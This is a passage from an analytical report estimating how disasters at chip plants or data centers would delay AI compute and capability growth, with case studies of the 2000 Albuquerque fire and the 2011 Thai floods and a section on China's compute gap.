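| Delay at any later time, if growth resumes from the lower base | 6 months | 6 months |

Slower growth makes the initial shortfall smaller but the recovery longer, because it takes more time for new chips to swamp the loss.

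Chip supply could plausibly return to its old growth path after light damage, when a fab mainly needs cleaning, spare parts and tests. After heavy damage, the fab would need new machines that would otherwise have gone to new fabs, so supply would more likely grow from a lower base. Chipmakers could erase the delay only by producing more than they had planned before the disaster, which is difficult when their plants are already running at full capacity.

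### Chips in transit, ruined wafers and old chips

If a disaster halted the fabs, data centers would begin to run short of new machines four to eight months later, most likely after about five. Accelerators would keep shipping for about ten weeks, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a further lag of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use, with a median of about one quarter. A halt from January to June would therefore leave data centers short of new machines from roughly June to November.

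This lag gives developers time to prepare, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips lost. It can also hide how bad a disaster was, since AI companies might keep releasing models on schedule for half a year after an earthquake that wrecked their future supply.

If a fab stops for six months and also loses all its unfinished wafers, customers face a supply gap of about nine months instead of six. With T = 9, a nine-month gap would leave the stock at exactly half its trend.

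Old chips wearing out would add little to the slowdown from a short halt in supply, because the industry has grown so fast that most of its chips are new. According to Epoch AI, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, about a tenth of all the AI compute bought worldwide by the end of 2025. If sales double every nine months, chips from the past two years make up 84% of all the compute ever sold, and chips more than four years old make up only 2.5%. For much the same reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals.

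If operators scrapped every chip after four years, they would lose only about 1.5% of their compute during a six-month halt. They would lose 38% over three years, so wear becomes important in a long shortage. But operators often retire working chips because newer ones do more computation per watt. If they couldn't get newer chips, they would keep the old ones running longer.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents may understate how much some users would lose. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are apparently much better suited to this work. If all of that growth came from new chips, a six-month halt would leave agentic inference capacity at 47% of its trend, compared with 62% for ordinary compute. But some of the gain may have come from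 better software, and developers could keep improving software during the halt.

### A week, half a year and several years

If all new supply stopped for a week, the chip stock would be about 1.8% below trend. A year later, the world would be less than three days behind, provided output had returned to its old path. A delay of a few days would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary delays in releasing an AI model. The January 2025 earthquake was less disruptive than this example, since TSMC lost only 6 to 13 hours' worth of wafers. A week's stoppage could still inconvenience a developer waiting for a particular shipment.

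A disaster that closed one group of plants for six months would be much more serious, but it would probably not stop all new supply. With T = 9 and a return to the old path, the delay depends on the share of new AI chips lost during those six months:

| Share of new supply lost | Stock when the plants reopen, as a share of trend | Delay at that point | Delay six months later | Delay after a further year |
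|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91% | 1.3 months | 0.8 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 81% | 2.7 months | 1.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 100% | 63% | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.3 months |

It is hard to say which row fits the loss of TSMC's fabs at Tainan. AI chips took only about 12% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025, so if Tainan made four-fifths of all leading-edge wafers (an invented figure), the remaining fifth would still have covered all AI production that year. The margin is thinner now. New compute has grown 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold, so the number of AI chips has presumably also grown about 1.6-fold a year. If silicon per chip and total leading-edge wafer output had stayed the same, AI's share would have reached about 19% in 2026.

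Phone makers would also have to give up nearly all their wafers, and the surviving fabs would have to be able to make the same AI chips. TSMC's other leading-edge fabs in Taiwan make the newer 2-nanometer generation, and converting their production lines or redesigning the chips could take longer than the repairs in Tainan. Losing half the AI chip supply seems a reasonable middle estimate, but the true loss could be much larger or smaller.

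The estimate is simpler for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, because there are almost no buyers outside AI to outbid. If a packaging plant handles a quarter of the world's AI chips, closing it removes about a quarter of new supply until TSMC can add capacity at its other sites.

The worst case is losing most of Taiwan's leading-edge output for several years. No natural disaster has come close to this, and it would take something like an extremely destructive earthquake at Tainan combined with serious damage at the other sites. Suppose that 80% of planned new supply is missing for three years, about the time TSMC needs to build a fab. The stock would have grown 16-fold on its old trend. With only a fifth of the planned additions, it would grow fourfold, leaving it at 25% of trend and 18 months behind.

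Even this assumes that the surviving plants expand as quickly as the industry had planned to. If their output instead stays at a fifth of what the industry made before the disaster, the stock grows by only 55% in three years and the world ends up 30 months behind. Scrapping chips at four years old would add nearly four months to that delay. Most of the delay would last, because new fabs would have to compete for ASML's limited supply of EUV machines, making output very unlikely to jump back to its old path.

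### How long could frontier developers outbid everyone else?

A break in chip supply would slow the frontier less than it slowed growth in the world's AI compute if frontier developers could take chips from other users. They have some room to do this, because the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents made up only 38% to 51% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. If all five developers were growing at that pace and new supply stopped for six months, they could stay on schedule by raising their share of the world's compute from about 40% to about 80%. They could cope with a partial loss of supply much more easily. If half of all new chips disappeared, they could in principle still buy everything they had planned to, as long as they normally bought less than half of new chips.

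In practice, frontier developers couldn't get most of the other compute that quickly. Some of it is in China, which had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a tenth of all the AI compute ever sold. That total is inferred from Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute. Much of the rest is used to choose advertisements, recommend videos or run other companies' models, often under long contracts. Five powerful companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta could move some chips from advertising to their frontier divisions, but they would lose revenue.

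Prices rise well before spare compute runs out. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 without any disaster, and Epoch AI considered purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its reported spending on cloud compute in all of 2025. Developers with fast-growing revenue could pay a lot in a shortage, but they would have to pass some of the cost on to customers or spend less on something else.

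Frontier developers also have less and less room to replace lost chips by outbidding other buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold in 2026 while the world's grows 2.6-fold, their share will reach 23% to 31% by year-end. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with a 20% share and grow a third faster than the world reach about 80% within five years. At that point they would have hardly any other buyers to outbid, so a loss of chips would slow them about as much as it slowed everyone.

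### From lost compute to lost capability

A developer with 63% of its planned compute doesn't have models that are 63% as good. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

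Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined how this trend would respond if compute grew more slowly. They start from the idea that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

With better algorithms, a developer gets the same result from less compute. The rate at which algorithms improve depends on the compute E that researchers use for experiments:

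dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. When research compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, algorithms improve at λ/β times that rate. Putting the two equations together gives:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

The factor ε measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute would by itself make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. For λ/β they use an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. If training and experiments each get a constant share of compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the second halves the first.

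Staff can partly make up for missing compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and kept staff growing at OpenAI's pace of 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for about 91% of the variation, or about 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the result decisive.

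Their forecasts show that a lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress by years. They used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI system that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years late. If returns to compute are falling, as the flattening might suggest, the delays are longer.

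A natural disaster would usually cause only a temporary halt. If growth then returned to its former rate, later milestones would all slip by about the same number of months. For example, if the time horizon would otherwise have doubled every seven months, a six-month delay would leave AI systems able to do tasks about 55% as long as they could have done at that date without the delay. They would be able to do the longer tasks six months later.

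The next major model might still arrive on time. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training takes 10% of research compute. If a developer's compute had been due to grow 2.5-fold a year but stayed flat for six months, the developer could still train a model with 1.6 times as much compute as before by raising training's share to 16%. But it would have about 41% less compute for experiments than it had planned, so the delay would appear mainly in later models.

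### Do better algorithms need more chips?

About half of the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predict comes from their assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute. With λ/β at 0.95, about 51% of the growth in the time horizon comes directly from extra training compute and 49% from better algorithms. Their test on Llama and Qwen supports only the direct effect, because it holds the algorithms fixed. If algorithms improved just as quickly without any growth in research compute, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 26%, not 50%.

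This gives a low and a high estimate for each disaster. The delays below are as of the end of the shortage and assume T = 9 and no outbidding of other users.

| Loss of new supply | Delay in world compute | Delay in capability if algorithms keep improving at full speed | Delay in capability if algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it for a week | 1 week | About half a week | 1 week |
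| Half of it for six months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 months |
| All of it for six months | 6 months | 3.1 months | 6 months |
| 80% of it for three years; surviving plants expand as planned | 18 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 80% of it for three years; surviving plants do not expand | 30 months | 16 months | 30 months |

How much progress comes from training compute and how much from better algorithms is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly twofold to 37-fold. If the true rate is near the top of that range, training compute matters much less than the table implies, and progress depends nearly entirely on whatever drives algorithmic improvement.

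For a short halt, the lower estimates are probably closer, because researchers would still have all their existing chips. In the equation for algorithms, if research compute stops growing and β is 1 (chosen only for simplicity), algorithms improve over t years by a factor of 1 + g × t, where g is their continuous growth rate before the halt. With compute previously growing 2.5-fold a year, g is about 0.87. Algorithms would then improve 1.44-fold in six months instead of the usual 1.55-fold. The time horizon would make about 40% of its normal progress, so it would be 3.6 months behind when chips started arriving again. If compute then resumed growing from its lower base, the delay would slowly rise toward six months, because researchers would still be running fewer experiments than they would have without the halt.

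Epoch AI similarly expects no "wall" in AI progress from a general slowdown in compute, since companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

A chip shortage could also make researchers look harder for ways to save compute. Epoch AI expects that a compute crunch may lead AI companies to work more on cheaper ways to serve their models, and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that developers under a deliberate limit on pretraining, the first stage of training, would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage, and use the waiting time to find better training methods. Developers waiting for chips would have the same incentive.

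DeepSeek's R1 model is weak evidence of how much chip scarcity improves efficiency, although it is the usual example. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip exports to China. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year anyway, so a company that matches a rival's model some months later should expect to spend less, even if it has plenty of chips.

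More recent evidence suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, so if capability growth strictly followed compute growth, progress would not have sped up. But reasoning models may have been an unusually large discovery that developers can't repeat whenever they run short of chips.

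In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Their measure, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

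This could mean that OpenAI has found much better algorithms, but it could also mean that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare compute within a few months. The timing fits this explanation, although gw does not claim to have proved it.

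The loss data isn't good evidence about a shortage under either explanation. If better algorithms caused the entire improvement, OpenAI still developed them while its compute was quadrupling each year. If spare compute caused much of it, a disaster that left developers without spare compute would make another such jump less likely.

Pretraining loss also does not capture a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Developers short of chips could look for similar gains without a larger pretraining run, but reinforcement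 learning also needs a lot of compute because the model must make a huge number of attempts.

AI systems that do research could make progress either less or more dependent on chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a "software-only singularity", in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. If skilled labor is the main limit on progress, enough automated researchers could keep algorithms improving through a long chip shortage. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. But automated researchers also run on chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Unlike a developer in 2024, one that relies on such agents would lose some of its research workforce when it lost compute.

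## Which developers would gain or lose ground?

A data center disaster is more likely than a chip-plant disaster to change the order of frontier developers, because it takes compute from one or two of them while the rest keep growing. A long stoppage at TSMC would hurt all the American developers together, which would tend to preserve the existing order, with some advantage to Google because it owns the most chips. The best evidence on how disasters change rankings comes from two older industries. A fire in the mobile phone industry and a flood in the hard drive industry each hurt one company much more than its main rival, though both changed the market less than people often suppose.

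### The Albuquerque fire

On March 17, 2000, a small fire broke out at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived, according to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, part of a company history. But smoke and water contaminated millions of chips, almost the plant's entire stock (*Ericsson versus Nokia*, 2008). The plant's two largest customers, Nokia and Ericsson, needed the chips for mobile phones. The plant's managers promised that production would recover within days, but it took months.

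Nokia's managers went at once to Philips' head office in Amsterdam to demand extra resources, and they secured spare capacity at other Philips plants. Its engineers altered some phones so that they could use chips from Japanese and American suppliers. Ericsson accepted the early assurances and waited. A few years before, it had decided to buy key parts from a single source, and by the time it looked for another, Nokia had taken the available capacity. Ericsson made more of the chips in Sweden but still ended up about 7 million phones short. One executive admitted that the company had no "Plan B", according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Managing Risk in the Supply Chain*.

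The usual estimate of Ericsson's lost sales, $400 million, looks too low. Ericsson reported selling 43.3 million phones in 2000 for 56.3 billion kronor, or about $145 each at that summer's exchange rate. Seven million phones at that price would have brought in about $1 billion. The $400 million figure may cover only part of the year.

### Was Ericsson already losing?

Ericsson's market share suggests a longer decline, though many retellings treat the fire as the reason it left the phone business. The figures for 1997 and 1998 come from Gartner (1999), those for 1999 and 2000 from Gartner (2001), and those for 2001 from a Gartner table excerpted in The Media Leader. The excerpt doesn't state Nokia's share, which has to be calculated from the others.

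| Year | Nokia | Motorola | Ericsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19.1% | 23.5% | 14.8% |
| 1998 | 22.9% | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| 1999 | 26.9% | 16.9% | 10.5% |
| 2000 (year of the fire) | 30.6% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| 2001 | About 35% | 14.8% | 6.7% |

Ericsson's largest one-year fall in market share, of 4.1 percentage points, came in 1999, before the fire. In 2000 it lost only half a point and stayed in third place. Its phone sales grew by 39% that year, but the market grew by 46%.

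If Ericsson had sold the 7 million missing phones at its rivals' expense, its share in 2000 would have been about 11.7%, a modest recovery but still well below its 1998 share and the 15% it had hoped for. Even if all 7 million buyers chose a Nokia, the fire accounts for only 1.7 points of Nokia's 3.7-point rise.

Ericsson had serious problems with its phones. It showed the T28 in 1998 but could not sell it until September 1999, and had already stopped making the previous model. The T28 also had a fragile cover and a faulty signal amplifier, according to Ericsson's *Problems with mobile phones*. Buyers were also moving to cheaper phones. Ericsson's president, Kurt Hellström, conceded in July 2000 that the company had not kept up with that shift since late 1999, according to CNNfn's *Ericsson investors hang up* (2000).

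The fire still did lasting harm because of when it happened. Norrman and Jansson (2004), in *Ericsson's proactive supply chain risk management approach after a serious sub‐supplier accident*, describe its impact on Ericsson as huge, which is fair with regard to the company's finances. Missing parts left factories underused, which Hellström said forced the company into expensive restructuring. By the end of the year the market had too many phones and prices were falling, so Ericsson couldn't simply make up its lost sales later. The phone division lost 24 billion kronor in 2000, about half of it in restructuring costs. Ericsson fell to fifth place in 2001 and merged its phone business with Sony's. The joint company had only 6.2% of the market in 2004, according to Gartner.

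An AI developer would be in Ericsson's position if its latest model had disappointed customers just before it lost its compute. The same loss would probably do less harm to a developer with a popular model and plenty of cash.

### The Thai floods

The 2011 floods in Thailand are a clearer test, because the two leading makers of hard drives were close competitors beforehand. Thailand made nearly 43% of the world's hard drives, according to State of the Planet (2014). Western Digital's factory at Bang Pa-in was under six feet of water from October 15, while Seagate's Thai plant stayed dry. The before-and-after figures are from the research firm IHS, as reported by Semiconductor Digest, except revenue, which is shipments multiplied by average price.

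| | Western Digital, Q3 2011 | Western Digital, Q4 2011 | Seagate, Q3 2011 | Seagate, Q4 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives shipped | 57.8 million | 28.5 million | 50.8 million | 46.9 million |
| Market share | 33% | 23% | 29% | 38% |
| Average price | $46 | $69 | $55 | $68 |
| Implied revenue | $2.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

Seagate overtook Western Digital to take first place without needing any spare capacity. Its shipments fell 8% from the previous quarter, while Western Digital's fell by half. Higher prices limited Western Digital's revenue loss to about a quarter, and both companies' gross margins rose to record highs.

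Western Digital restarted one building at Bang Pa-in on November 30, 46 days after the water came in, according to StorageReview's *Western Digital Offers Update on Thailand Factory Recovery Efforts and Market Effects*. But another of its Thai plants was still flooded at the time, and the company expected to regain its old capacity only by the third quarter of 2012, TWICE reported. In interviews for *Crisis management*, Western Digital's managers gave the company's strong cash position as one of four reasons for its quick recovery.

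By the second quarter of 2012 Western Digital was back in first place, with 45% of the market to Seagate's 42%, according to StorageNewsletter's *1/WD*. But those shares overstate its recovery, because Western Digital had bought Hitachi's drive business in the meantime and Seagate had bought Samsung's. Before the floods, Western Digital and Hitachi together had 51% of the market, and Seagate and Samsung had 36%, so the combined lead had shrunk from 15 points to 3. Some of that shift may have come from the takeovers rather than the floods, since computer makers like to divide their orders among several suppliers.

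### When everyone runs short

A shortage that affects every competitor seems to change their ranking less. In 2010, a chip shortage cost Ericsson's network equipment business 3 to 4 billion kronor in sales in one quarter, but its rivals Alcatel-Lucent and Nokia Siemens Networks suffered too, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ericsson Profit Misses Views Amid Supply Crunch*. Chipmakers had cut back during the financial crisis and could not expand quickly enough afterwards. *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) reports fierce competition for the remaining wafer capacity.

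After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, drive shipments rose. Some computer makers had ordered early because they feared a shortage, according to Power Systems Design. AI companies would have the same incentive after an earthquake in Taiwan, and the ones that ordered first could leave less for everyone else.

The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 hit the whole car industry, but not equally. In the spring of 2020, carmakers closed factories and cut their chip orders. Computer and electronics makers took the capacity, and when car sales recovered later that year, the carmakers had to wait behind them. Car chips brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue, so carmakers had little influence there.

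Toyota coped better with the chip shortage at first because, after the 2011 earthquake, it had asked its suppliers to keep months' worth of chips. In 2021 it sold more vehicles in the United States than General Motors, which had led that market since 1931. But Toyota's chip stockpile did not last, and it also had to cut production sharply in the autumn of 2021. General Motors regained the lead in 2022. Toyota's inventory was enough to put it ahead of General Motors, but only for about as long as the shortage was severe.

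### How suppliers divide scarce chips

TSMC's customers forecast their needs and order wafers many months ahead rather than bidding at auction, and some pay in advance to reserve capacity. Nvidia has told investors that it has paid deposits and premiums and placed orders it could not cancel. Such commitments can put a customer ahead of one who offers more money after a disaster. But they don't restore lost production, and if all the large customers have prepaid, TSMC still has to choose among them.

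Memory makers have relied much more on price. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). The three big suppliers moved most of their wafer capacity to high-bandwidth memory and server products, leaving less for phones and personal computers. Matsuoka also cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate data center program has claimed up to 40% of the world's DRAM output.

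AI companies have mostly been able to outbid phone and equipment makers in this shortage. Mukherjee's *Ericsson second-quarter profit tops expectations, warns on AI costs* reported in July 2026 that AI demand was raising Ericsson's component costs. But this ability to outbid other industries would not determine which AI company came first.

Contracts partly determine who gets scarce supplies after a disaster. A force majeure clause excuses a company that cannot deliver because of an event outside its control, such as an earthquake. If a seller of goods can meet only part of its commitments, the default rule in American sales law, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, requires it to divide what it has among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. The seller may include regular customers who have no current contract, and it may keep some for its own manufacturing. A buyer whose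 share shrinks substantially can accept the smaller share or cancel.

That rule would allow but not require an equal percentage cut for everybody. The parties can also agree to different terms, and contracts with TSMC may fall under another country's law. A developer that rents Nvidia chips depends on at least three such decisions: how TSMC divides wafers among chip designers, how Nvidia divides accelerators among cloud companies, and how the cloud company divides computing time among tenants.

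Cloud contracts give AI developers limited protection after a disaster. Amazon's standard AWS agreement excuses either party's failures when they are caused by events beyond its reasonable control, including power outages, earthquakes and storms, but customers must still pay what they owe. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own agreements, and the public knows little about which customers would get priority under them. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity under take-or-pay contracts, in which customers pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. These contracts at least give customers a firm claim on machines that still work.

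Governments can also change who gets chips first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the United States has been able to order companies to fill national-defense orders before others. It could apply such a power to Nvidia, Micron or TSMC's Arizona fabs, but not directly to a fab in Taiwan, where it would have to rely on persuasion. During the car-chip shortage, the American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan for help, and TSMC raised its output of one important type of car chip by about 60% in 2021, but the shortage continued into 2022. If Washington intervened after a disaster in Taiwan, a developer with large defense contracts might get chips it could not have got by outbidding others.

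### Owners and renters

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Most of that was in its own TPUs. OpenAI rented compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

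Owning chips is a large advantage when new ones become expensive. Matsuoka compares the cost of running AI models by how much data a chip reads from memory, because a model has to read its active parameters again and again as it writes:

cost per petabyte = (purchase cost per hour + running cost per hour) ÷ petabytes read per hour

An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs about $0.32 an hour to run and reads about 6 petabytes in that time, which works out to $0.054 per petabyte. A new GB300, one of Nvidia's later chips, reads nearly 16 petabytes an hour. It costs about $0.40 an hour to run, plus $2.36 an hour for the purchase price spread over four years, for a total of $0.174 per petabyte. A newcomer buying GB300s therefore pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte as the H100 owner. If a disaster doubled the price of accelerators, the newcomer's cost would rise to about $0.32 per petabyte,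 or six times the owner's.

This overstates how cheap old chips are during a shortage. An owner who uses an H100 gives up the rent it could earn, and that rent would rise with the price of new chips. But the owner can choose between renting the chip out and using it. A renter has the same choice only until its contract ends, when the owner can raise the price or take the chips back.

Cloud providers would have reasons to keep supplying compute to the AI developers that rent from them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so cutting a developer's compute would reduce both the provider's rental income and the value of its investment. Google is in the most awkward position because Google DeepMind cannot use any chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

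### After a disaster at a chip plant

If TSMC's main fabs stopped, every American frontier developer would get fewer chips than it had planned on. (Chinese developers, with their separate supply chain, are another matter.) The ones that had planned to grow fastest would lose most. Suppose developer A has 1.6 million H100-equivalents and plans to double its compute in a year, while B has 1.2 million and plans to quadruple it. These starting points are close to those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the growth rates are invented. A year later, they would have:

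| Share of planned new chips that arrives | A | B | Who leads in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 million | 4.8 million | B, by 50% |
| Half | 2.4 million | 3.0 million | B, by 25% |
| None | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | A, by 33% |

A severe chip shortage would slow developers trying to overtake their rivals. It would favor developers that already have their chips over those that have only ordered them, and newcomers with hardly any chips would be worst off.

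Google would probably gain most, because Google DeepMind used only about 1.6 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Moving a fifth of the rest to Google DeepMind would increase its compute by about 43% without any new chips. Google would have to take that capacity from advertising, search or cloud customers, and contracts would protect some of the cloud customers. Meta could do the same on a smaller scale, while OpenAI and Anthropic could only ask their cloud providers for more capacity.

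Some chip-plant disasters would hurt some developers more than others. For example, if a packaging plant handled mostly Nvidia's chips, a fire there would favor developers that use TPUs and Trainium until TSMC moved work between its plants. No developer could do as Nokia did and quickly redesign around the missing part, because moving a chip to another manufacturer takes years.

### After a disaster at a data center

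Losing one large site looks much more like the Thai floods. Rivals would keep receiving chips, and a small loss could change a close ranking. At the end of 2025, losing Abilene would have reduced OpenAI's compute from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to 1.49 million, just below Google DeepMind's 1.58 million. The estimates are too uncertain to show which developer was ahead, but gaps of this size are easy to reverse.

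These losses also quickly become a smaller share of a developer's planned compute as new chips arrive. If a developer expected its compute to grow fourfold in a year but lost 39% of its starting amount, as Anthropic would in a disaster at New Carlisle, it would end the year about 10% below its plan.

The more lasting danger is that customers leave. A developer short of compute may have to turn away businesses that use its model through an API, and they can often switch to a rival's model in days. They could return just as quickly if the developer's next model were better, but some would stay with the rival, especially if they had rebuilt their tools around its model. In the meantime, the developer would lose revenue that would have paid for chips.

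Rivals might also rescue the affected developer by selling it capacity. In the phone case, Nokia had every reason to keep the scarce chips for itself, but AI companies already routinely rent compute to rivals. Besides renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX has signed leases with Google and with Reflection AI, a smaller developer, and Meta is setting up a business to resell compute, according to Matsuoka.

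An owner would gain from renting to a damaged rival if:

R > V + D

Here R is the rent for the chips, V is what their owner could earn by using them itself, and D is what the owner expects to lose by helping a competitor. After a disaster, R would be high because the victim would be desperate for chips. V is low for a company like SpaceX, if it has more chips than its own models need, and much higher for a company that is turning customers away. For Amazon, D may be negative when the competitor is Anthropic, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic and profits from its success.

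In December 2025, replacing everything at New Carlisle would have taken about 9% of Google's chips. Matsuoka gives a rate of about $1.25 billion a month for the whole Colossus 1 site. At that rate, the same amount of compute as New Carlisle had would cost about $2.1 billion a month, before any emergency premium. Finding spare chips might be harder than finding the money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was selling new capacity as fast as it could add it, so a cloud company would often have to disappoint one customer to help another.

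A rescue is therefore most likely when a cloud company partly owns the developer and the loss lasts weeks or months. SpaceXAI would lose most of its own compute and much of its rental income at once in an earthquake at Memphis. It would have a harder time finding replacement compute because no large cloud company is an investor with a comparable reason to free up capacity for it.

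## Would China catch up?

China probably would not catch up after a natural disaster, though the gap could narrow for a while. A long stoppage at TSMC would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because China makes some AI chips in its own fabs. But China is so far behind in compute that Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, would need about 36 years at its 2026 rate of output to match the chips already in the United States. China's best models are only months behind, so a bad disaster could bring them close to the American frontier, but taking the lead and keeping it would be much harder.

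### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, add to China's total, but Google and Amazon add far more to America's.

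Export controls keep EUV machines away from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei increasingly depends on. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometers this decade.

For now, memory limits Huawei even more than processors do. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 or so use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, or smuggled in during 2025, and about 80,000 use more recently smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, made by CXMT and XMC. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's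 output.

China's existing compute is harder to count. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many as at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter. But compute grew faster in the rest of the world, and Epoch AI found that China's share had fallen to just over 5%. Neither figure includes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes those and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese users need, is almost the same, though its author admits to a lot of guessing.

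The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Matsuoka judges at least as good as the leading American models of the time on long coding and agent tasks. American developers have since released stronger models, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models are again some months behind. Developers can use a new model internally before release, so comparing public models may understate the lag.

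Chinese developers can stay this close partly because catching up to the frontier costs less than advancing it. Matsuoka puts the cost of a frontier training run in 2026 at about $1.5 billion. A developer can start from an open-weight model and reach the previous frontier for tens of millions of dollars, through reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's answers), but only if someone else has already built the better model.

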